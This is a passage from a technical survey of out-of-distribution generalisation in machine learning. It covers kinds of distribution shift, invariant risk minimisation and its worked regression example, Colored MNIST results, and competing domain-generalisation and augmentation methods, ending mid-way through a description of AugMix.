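# Improving out-of-distribution generalisation in general

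## What out-of-distribution generalisation means and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict correctly on data that differ systematically from its training data. Standard learning theory covers an easier case, in which training examples and later examples are independent draws from one probability distribution. In practice, that condition often fails. Even when the task stays the same, the error rate can rise when a hospital uses a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from other hospitals, or when a biologist moves a wildlife camera to another valley.

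*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, an imagined set of labelled photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error with a shortcut, labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

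Real systems fail in the same way. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new pictures from those locations and 41% on pictures of the same species from nine other locations in the region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error to 8% and 20%, but it still more than doubled at the new locations. Scenery was therefore probably not the only cause, as lighting and camera type also differed.

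Larger models still have this weakness. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test set of 45 kinds of animal photographed against common and uncommon backgrounds. CLIP models, which are trained on a very large collection of captioned images from the web, are markedly less accurate when the background is uncommon.

### Domains, risk and spurious features

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. (Some papers write "environment".) Let $P_d$ be the distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ in domain $d$, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how wrong a single prediction is. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that domain is its expected loss there:

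$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, because $P_d$ is known only through samples. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore pools the examples from all training domains and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on them. With enough data, that average approximates the true risk, provided that later data follow the same distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) points out that this guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. The average still estimates the risk on the training distribution, which may differ from the risk on the new one.

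A spurious feature, such as pasture in pictures of cows, predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between pasture and cows is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength is evidence that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow, and pooling the two sets of pictures hides that difference.

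The OOD risk of a predictor is its highest risk over all the domains that might occur, including those absent from training:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_d(f)$$

A small example from the same paper shows how severe this standard is. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus further noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/11 (about 0.91) in the first domain and 20/21 (about 0.95) in the second. It predicts very well in both, with an error variance below 1. But if an intervention in a new domain fixes $X_2$ at one million whatever $Y$ is, the regression is wrong by more than 900,000.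 Since $X_2$ could be larger still, the regression's OOD risk has no upper limit. The rule "predict $Y = X_1$" has a finite OOD risk because its weight is correct in every domain, but its error variance in training is higher, at 10 or 20.

The set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{all}}$ needs some restriction, because otherwise it would include domains with all the labels swapped, and no predictor could do well across it. Arjovsky and colleagues allow hypothetical conditions, even one in which the Sun is switched off, but they keep the noise in $Y$ within a finite range. Applied work narrows the set to cases that matter to the user. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026), for instance, treats each climate regime or scenario of outside influences on the climate as a domain and aims for the lowest worst-case risk across them. Many benchmarks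 instead use the average error on new domains, which is a weaker criterion.

### Kinds of change

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the relation between input and label. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs sitting on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture looks nothing like the training data, but the correct label is still "dog". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in the relation between input and label. For example, the same symptoms may point to different diseases in two populations. If nothing else in the input distinguishes the populations, no fixed predictor can be right about both.

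Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, draw a finer distinction that matters for choosing a method. They start from the features of an input that do not determine its label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Some values $z$ of these features occur in only one of the two distributions; call this set $\mathcal{S}$. Other values occur in both; call that set $\mathcal{T}$. The paper then defines two quantities, each between 0 and 1:

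$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

The quantity $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures diversity shift, in which the test data has features that the training data lacks. New styles are the standard case. The PACS dataset has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object classes, and a model trained on three of these styles must recognise objects in the fourth. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ measures correlation shift, in which familiar features change their relation to the label. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, colour correlates strongly with the label in the training data, and the correlation reverses in the test data.

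Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for a range of datasets by training a network to tell training data from test data and examining the features it used. Most datasets showed almost entirely one kind of shift. They also compared ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect the same sort of test pictures. People can hardly see a difference between the two, but the estimate showed a non-trivial correlation shift.

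Sometimes the proportions of known groups change but no new domain appears. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, calls this subpopulation shift. One of its models classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, even though the training data included images from both regions. Average accuracy would hide this gap if most test images came from the Americas, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The boundary between subpopulation shift and a shift to new domains is not sharp. *Change is Hard* (2023) also uses the term "subpopulation shift" when an attribute is missing from the training data altogether.

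Common corruptions are damage to images from bad weather, poor lenses and file compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 types of computer-generated noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. The score is an average over types and severities, because common corruptions are not chosen with a particular classifier in mind.

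An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. An attacker who could replace the whole image could make any model fail, so the test needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and, most importantly, allowed changes. Usually the attacker can make any change whose size is at most $\varepsilon$, and three norms are common measures of size. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$.

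### A named set of perturbations against broad generalisation

A model that withstands attacks limited in one norm may fail against attacks limited in another, because each limit can allow changes that the other forbids. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the customary limits of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. Changing every value by 8/255, about 3% of the range, stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. Changing a single value by half the range stays within the $\ell_2$ limit but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

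Robustness to a named set of perturbations can at least be defined precisely, as robust accuracy, the share of test examples on which a model stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers run strong attacks to obtain an upper bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that random trials are a poor substitute because if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They also insist that robustness claims state a threat model, since a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

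Broad generalisation has no fixed list of allowed changes. Snow on a road sign alters far more of the picture than any usual norm limit allows, as Robey (2024) observes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, but a driver can still read the sign. Success on one named change may not carry over even to similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. A complete list may not be possible, as *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm limit does not imply robustness to realistic threats, but they think a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

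### How researchers test for it

A random split of the data does not test out-of-distribution generalisation. The handwriting samples behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but they were shuffled so that the training and test sets held similar mixtures. A good score on such a test is little evidence of how well a model will read a new writer's handwriting.

In domain generalisation, the most common form of the problem, the developer has labelled data from several domains but none from the target domain. Domain adaptation differs in that the developer also has data, usually unlabelled, from the target domain. For example, if a new hospital sends slides before training ends, the developer can fit the model to that hospital's scanner. This is useful, but it does not show how well the model will work at hospitals that have sent no data, so domain adaptation is a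 separate subject.

The usual test holds out one domain at a time. With PACS, a researcher trains a model on three of the four styles, measures its accuracy on the fourth, repeats this with each style held out, and averages the four scores. Other datasets have a fixed split. The tumour data in WILDS, for example, come from five hospitals, one of which is used only for testing.

The difficult part is choosing the settings. Every method has some, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and anyone who tunes them on the hidden domain has looked at the answer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe two ways to avoid this:

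- Keep back part of each training domain (a fifth, in their experiments), train on the rest, and take the settings that do best on the kept-back parts pooled together. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, take the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that the training and test domains come from one larger population of domains.

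They also report results with settings chosen on the test domain, limited to 20 evaluations per method, but do not regard this as valid benchmarking because a method with free access to the test domain could train on it. They consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. Their testbed, DomainBed, tries 20 random settings for each method and test domain. They ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in all, to avoid mistaking a lucky search for a better method.

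Accuracy on the hidden data can still mislead, because a model may score higher there merely by being better at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data; model B scores 90% and 76%. B is ahead on the shifted data by one point, but it has lost 14 points where A lost 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, for which accuracy on shifted data rises almost linearly with standard accuracy once both scales have been adjusted (a pattern known as accuracy on the line). Effective robustness is the distance of a model above that curve:

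$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{standard}}(f))$$

Suppose the curve predicts 70% accuracy on shifted data for a model with A's standard accuracy and 80% for a model with B's. Then A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −4 points.

High effective robustness alone does not make a training method worthwhile. Suppose a third model scores 90% and 80%, exactly on the curve, and a new method turns it into model A. Effective robustness rises from 0 to 5 points, but accuracy on the shifted data falls from 80% to 75%. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the shifted data, here −5 points, relative robustness, and say a useful method should improve both kinds of robustness. They are mainly interested in natural shifts, such as a new camera or a different way of collecting pictures, which arise without an attacker or deliberate editing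 of the images.

### Five positions

Researchers disagree about what produces broad generalisation. Arjovsky and colleagues argue for invariance, which means that a model should use only relations between features and label that hold in every training domain. Others favour widening the training conditions or training on the worst of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), for example, combines several types of attack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defend ordinary training, which matched the specialised methods in their experiments when carefully implemented. A fourth group credits broad pretraining, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the benefit mainly to the pretraining data. A fifth group argues that no method is general, because success requires an assumption about the shift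 that is, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "testable, plausible, or enforced by data collection".

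## The case for learning what stays the same across domains

According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a relation between features and label that holds in every training domain is more likely to hold in a new domain than one that varies. They compare this with inference in science, where the same equations describe a falling apple and the orbits of the planets. Because one law covers such different cases, physicists expect it to hold far more widely. Similarly, a relation that still holds when the hospital or camera changes probably does not depend on either.

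### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from causal inference. Suppose a label $Y$ depends on its direct causes plus some noise. An intervention elsewhere in the system, for example on one of the effects of $Y$, leaves the relation between $Y$ and its causes unchanged but may well change the relation between $Y$ and its effects.

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. As Arjovsky and colleagues describe it, the researcher regresses $Y$ on subsets of the input variables, separately in each domain, and looks for a subset whose residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values) have the same distribution in every domain. Such a subset may be the set of causes. Peters and his colleagues proved that this recovers the right relation when the data are Gaussian, the equations are linear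 and the domains differ through certain kinds of intervention.

The procedure is hard to apply to images. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and twenty variables already have more than a million subsets. The variables in an image are also single pixels, and no fixed set of pixels causes the label "cow". An invariant relation in images has to involve features that a network computes from many pixels.

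### The regression example in full

The small example from the previous section shows how hard it is to find the invariant relation. Its equations are

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 for any $\sigma^2$. A regression on $X_2$ alone has a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$. For the regression on both, note that $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its noise variance:

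$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

| Regression of $Y$ on | Weights at $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2=20$ | Error variance in the two domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the weights 1 and 0 are the same in both domains, and the rule that uses them has by far the largest training error. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives weights of 1/16 and 15/16, so the pooled model also makes large errors when an intervention sets $X_2$ to an extreme value.

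The pooled model can also fail without such an intervention. In a new domain with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $X_1$ almost determines $Y$, and the rule "predict $Y = X_1$" has an error variance of 0.01. The pooled model still gives most of the weight to $X_2$, and its error variance is 0.88.

Two obvious remedies do not help. The first is to minimise the loss in the worse of the two training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting model also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the domain losses. Here, such a model gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

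The other is invariant causal prediction, which rejects the correct regression because its residual variances differ (10 and 20). The incorrect regression, which uses both variables, comes much closer to passing the test because its residual variances are 0.91 and 0.95.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore test for something else. Let $\Phi$ be the part of a model that turns an input into features, and let $w$ be the classifier (or final regression) that turns features into a prediction. They say that $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor if a single $w$ is the best possible one in every domain at once. For the usual losses, this means that inputs with the same features have the same expected label in every domain:

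$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h] = \mathbb{E}_{d'}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h] \quad \text{for all domains } d, d'$$

The noise around that expected label may vary, so the rule $Y = X_1$ qualifies.

Invariance alone is not enough, because a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero is also invariant in the example. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for the lowest training loss among invariant predictors:

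$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}} R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } d \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}$$

Each constraint contains its own minimisation problem, so the full problem is too hard to solve directly when the model is a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty, in several steps.

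They first consider penalising the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain, but this works badly. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where training adjusts $c$ and the right answer is $c=0$. If $c$ is not zero, the best regression in each domain can undo the shrinkage by giving $cX_2$ a weight proportional to $1/c$. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero but drops to zero at $c=0$, so gradient descent moves away from the solution.

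A better penalty measures how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the best regression. For squared error, this amounts to the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$. This penalty is smooth and is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

One loophole remains. If training multiplies the features by a small number and divides $w$ by the same number, the predictions do not change but the penalty shrinks towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ in advance. This costs nothing, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. They also prove that for linear predictors $w$ can be the single number 1.0. The practical method, IRMv1, is then

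$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}} \left[ R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_d(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and outputs the prediction. The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $w$ is a dummy classifier that multiplies every prediction by 1 and so changes nothing. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ shows whether the loss in domain $d$ would fall if all predictions there were scaled slightly up or down. If so, the model is not optimal for that domain. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance between the terms, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

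In the regression example, the gradient for the pooled model is about +0.59 in the domain with $\sigma^2=10$ and −0.59 in the other. The loss in one domain would fall if the predictions shrank, and in the other if they grew. These gradients cancel when the data are pooled, so ordinary training settles there. The penalty squares them first, so they add up. For a linear model with weights $a$ and $b$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$, the penalty is zero in a domain when

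$$\sigma^2\,[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)] = b^2$$

This equation can hold for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ only if $b=0$, and then $a$ must be 0 or 1. The training loss is lower at $a=1$, which is the causal rule. With only one training domain, a curve of weights would satisfy the equation, including the ordinary regression weights.

The penalty needs a large weight. The causal rule has a total training loss of 30, against about 1.9 for the pooled model, so it gives a lower value of the objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 41. In Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a version of this problem, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the error.

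### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on a nonlinear problem, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits mentioned earlier, in three steps:

1. Give each handwritten digit a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. A perfect reader of digits can therefore be right only 75% of the time.
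3. Choose red or green according to the final label, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

A model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in testing. The table gives mean accuracies over ten runs.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
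| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way was slightly more accurate during training than colour alone would allow, so it also used some information about shape, but it mostly relied on colour. IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, about six points below a network that never saw colour. Its only information about which feature was spurious was the difference between swap rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

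This result depends heavily on the settings. Robey reports a comparison on Colored MNIST in which researchers chose the settings by leaving out each training domain in turn. IRM reached only 23.1% accuracy in the reversed domain, with a standard error or deviation of 10.7 points, and ordinary training reached 10.0%. The selection rule is a likely reason, because colour predicts the label well in both training domains, so a model that relies on colour scores well on whichever one is left out.

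### Conditions for invariance to help

Invariance across the training domains does not guarantee invariance everywhere. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so every relation in one half also holds in the other, and comparing them doesn't show which relations would fail elsewhere. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains does extend to all domains if the training domains are numerous and varied enough. With $m$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs), the number of training domains must exceed $m - r + m/r$. For ten inputs and a rank of five, that means at least eight domains.

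*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two domains were enough in Colored MNIST. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) acknowledges that later work constructed data on which the IRM objective fails.

Even a truly invariant predictor is not always the best one. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition under which it has the lowest worst-case risk, including for nonlinear models. Here, a feature $h(X)$ is invariant if the distribution of labels given $h(X)$ is the same in all domains. The condition is that every possible domain has a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input gives no information about the label beyond what $h(X)$ gives.

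Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help to identify it. If the possible test domains include photographs like this, a model that uses only the animal's appearance is optimal. If every test picture shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always carries some information, and a model that ignores it loses accuracy for no benefit. The set of possible domains can also be too large. If it includes pictures taken in complete darkness, the animal's appearance is not an invariant feature either.

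The case for invariance rests on an assumption about future domains. Arjovsky (2019) accepts this in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calling the problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand".

Arjovsky and colleagues also expect the benefit of IRM to depend on where the labels come from. When people label photographs, they respond to the picture, and people in different places respond in much the same way. The relation between picture and label is therefore often stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of success, though it can still fail if there is too little data or the new pictures are unlike any in training. Arjovsky and colleagues see more scope for IRM when the label has another source, as when a model must predict a patient's biopsy result from an X-ray.

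### Matching features or gradients instead

Well-known methods differ in which quantity they require to stay the same across domains. CORAL penalises differences in feature covariances between domains. DANN trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and trains the feature extractor to prevent this. Both aim for features whose distribution $P(\Phi(X))$ is the same in every domain, whereas IRM concerns the distribution of the label given the features, $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$.

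Matching feature distributions can remove the right feature. In the regression example, the variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a method that requires equal distributions must reject $X_1$. The only linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the same variance in both domains is zero.

Matching feature distributions across domains can also keep the wrong feature. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red in each training domain, so colour already has the same distribution in both and the matching penalty does not push the model to drop it. In the comparison Robey reports, CORAL reached 10.2% accuracy in the reversed domain and DANN 10.0%, which is what a model gets by using only colour.

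Arjovsky and colleagues add a case in which only the class proportions change, with half the examples positive in one domain and 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. A classifier that labels half the examples positive in the first domain must then do the same in the second, where it can be right on at most 60% of the examples, made up of the 10% that are negative and the 50% it labels positive. (The paper gives a limit of 20%, which appears to be a slip.) A classifier trained on the first domain without matching could do well on both.

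A natural fix is to match the features separately within each class. In principle this can solve Colored MNIST, because the digit shapes within each class have the same distribution in every domain. It would fail if one domain had more sevens and fewer nines, even if the shape of a seven stayed the same. In Robey's comparison, the class-by-class version of DANN also reached only 9.9% in the reversed domain, though the selection rule may again have favoured models that use colour.

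For each training example, Fishr computes a gradient, which is how the loss would change with the model's parameters. It penalises differences between domains in the variance of these gradients. Unlike matching feature distributions, this takes the labels into account. But the variance also depends on how noisy the labels are. In the regression example, when the model follows the causal rule, the gradient with respect to the weight on $X_1$ has a variance of 400 in one domain and 1,600 in the other. The penalty would therefore count against the correct answer, much as invariant causal prediction does.

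### Learning how domains differ

Another approach is to learn what changes between domains and then train a model to ignore it. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that a function $G(x,d)$ turns an underlying input $x$ into its appearance in domain $d$, and that the label does not depend on the domain. A slide of the same tissue, for instance, has different colours in different hospitals, but the tissue is cancerous or healthy regardless. They then require the prediction to stay the same under every such change:

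$$\min_f \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = f(G(x,d)) \ \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and every domain } d$$

Under these assumptions, they prove that this is equivalent to minimising the worst-case risk over all domains, provided the search is limited to predictors that satisfy the constraint.

Nobody knows $G$ for real images, so they approximate it with an image-translation network called MUNIT. This network separates the content of an image from a code for its style and can redraw the content in another style. It needs images from the training domains but no class labels. As Robey sets out the algorithm, each training step then works as follows:

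1. Redraw each image in the batch with a randomly chosen style code.
2. Measure the average difference between the model's predictions for the original and redrawn images.
3. Update the model to reduce its classification loss plus $\lambda$ times that difference.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the difference is above a small margin $\gamma$, and lower it, though never below zero, if the difference is under the margin.

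The last step makes the method less dependent on a hand-picked penalty than IRM is. On Colored MNIST, with each of the three domains held out in turn, the method's average accuracy was 68.5%, against 58.1% with a fixed $\lambda$ and 36.7% for ordinary training. Simply adding the redrawn images to the training data gave 48.3%. The method reached 63.5% in the reversed domain, which is surprising because colour depends on the label in Colored MNIST, and this breaks the method's main assumption. Robey attributes the result to the translation network redrawing red digits in green, so that the constraint makes the model give the same answer for both colours.

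On the tumour slides in WILDS, the method reached 94.8% accuracy at the unseen hospital, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training, 60.9% for IRM and 59.2% for CORAL. Much of this gain probably comes from the learned changes in colour and brightness, which resemble the real differences between hospitals. Replacing the translation network with standard image alterations, such as random colour changes, worked almost as well.

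On satellite images, where places differ in more than colour, accuracy was only one point higher than with ordinary training (52.3% against 51.3%). On PACS, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6%. Most of that gain came from sketches, which rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, while art paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

All these comparisons date from 2021. They suggest the method works best when the translation network can reproduce the change the model will encounter. The network must also preserve the content. If it turned a three into an eight, the constraint would train the model to ignore the difference between the two digits.

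### Invariance without domain labels

The methods described so far need to know which domain each training example came from. This is awkward when conditions change gradually, for example when daylight fades while a robot collects data. Majumdar proposes using the order in which the data arrived instead. The method trains features that support accurate predictions but show no detectable change from the start of the data to the end.

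To detect change, the method compares the features of each new example with those of earlier examples and computes a p-value, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. It then tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform. Large winnings are evidence of a shift, so Majumdar adds a smooth version of them to the training loss as a penalty.

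Majumdar tried this on a version of Colored MNIST with swap rates of 0.1 in the first half of the data and 0.4 in the second. The method performed about as well as IRM in the reversed domain, even though IRM was given the point where the rate changed. This task is easier than the original in one respect, because colour predicts the label correctly in only 75% of the training data on average, no more often than digit shape does, compared with 85% in the original.

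The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Majumdar varied them on a simpler problem with two input variables, test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%. The highest score possible without the spurious feature was again 75%.

Majumdar also describes how the method can fail when the training data do not vary in the right way. If the colours of a robot's table and bowl vary only in how much blue and green they contain, features that ignore blue and green but respond to red will not change during training. A robot that uses those features may then fail when the table is red. Methods that compare labelled domains have the same weakness.

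Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, use language to decide what should stay the same. They argue that patterns shared by all the training domains can still include spurious ones, and that image encoders retain a good deal of information about the domain. The text encoders they measured retained almost none. They therefore take the phrase "a photo of a", followed by the class name, and use CLIP's text encoder to turn it into a fixed vector, the anchor for that class. The image network then learns to place pictures near their anchors by minimising

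$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sem}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{comp}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is a classification loss that is lower when a picture is closer to its own anchor than to the others. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ pulls the average feature of each class towards its anchor, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{comp}}$ makes the features within a class point in the same direction, which removes style differences along with other variation.

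Lyou and colleagues report that their method averaged 79.5% across five standard benchmarks with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, against 75.5% for the best earlier method they compared. When it started from CLIP's image encoder, it averaged 86.3%, against 79.2%. On the camera-trap pictures of Beery, Van Horn and Perona, the CLIP version reached 75.1%, almost 12 points above the best earlier result.

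Some of their other experiments suggest that language is only part of the explanation. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, text anchors scored 79.0%, random vectors used in their place scored 76.6%, and the best earlier method scored 74.4%. So fixed targets and tight classes account for much of the gain there. The meaning of the words mattered far more on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Random anchors scored 36.4% on it and text anchors scored 58.3%.

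Lyou and colleagues warn that the networks may have been pretrained on pictures like those in the test domains, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is true generalisation. To reduce this risk, they also tested DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and still found a clear gain. The results are good evidence for removing variation within a class. However, they do not test Arjovsky and colleagues' claim that differences between domains reveal which features are spurious, because none of the three loss terms uses information about which domain a picture comes from.

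## The case for training on wider and worse conditions

Invariance methods look for relations that stay the same across the existing training domains. Other researchers change the training conditions instead. They expect a model to handle a new camera or a snowy road if it has been trained on many altered versions of its data, or if training has concentrated on the conditions where it performs worst.

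The worst-case version of this idea is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, the uncertainty set, and looks for the model with the lowest risk on the worst of them:

$$\min_f \ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

The OOD risk has the same form, but it covers all domains that might occur, and nobody has data from most of them. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the missing data.

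### Random augmentation

The simplest way to widen the training data is to alter each image at random and keep its label. A fixed list of alterations works poorly, because networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, try to prevent this with variety. For each training image, their method takes these steps:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as a rotation or a sideways shift, and apply them one after another at random strengths.
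2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
3. Average the three altered images pixel by pixel, with random weights.
4. Average the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging adds variety but keeps the result fairly close to the original. The method makes two such images from each original and trains the network to give similar predictions for all three:

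$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\mathrm{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\mathrm{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

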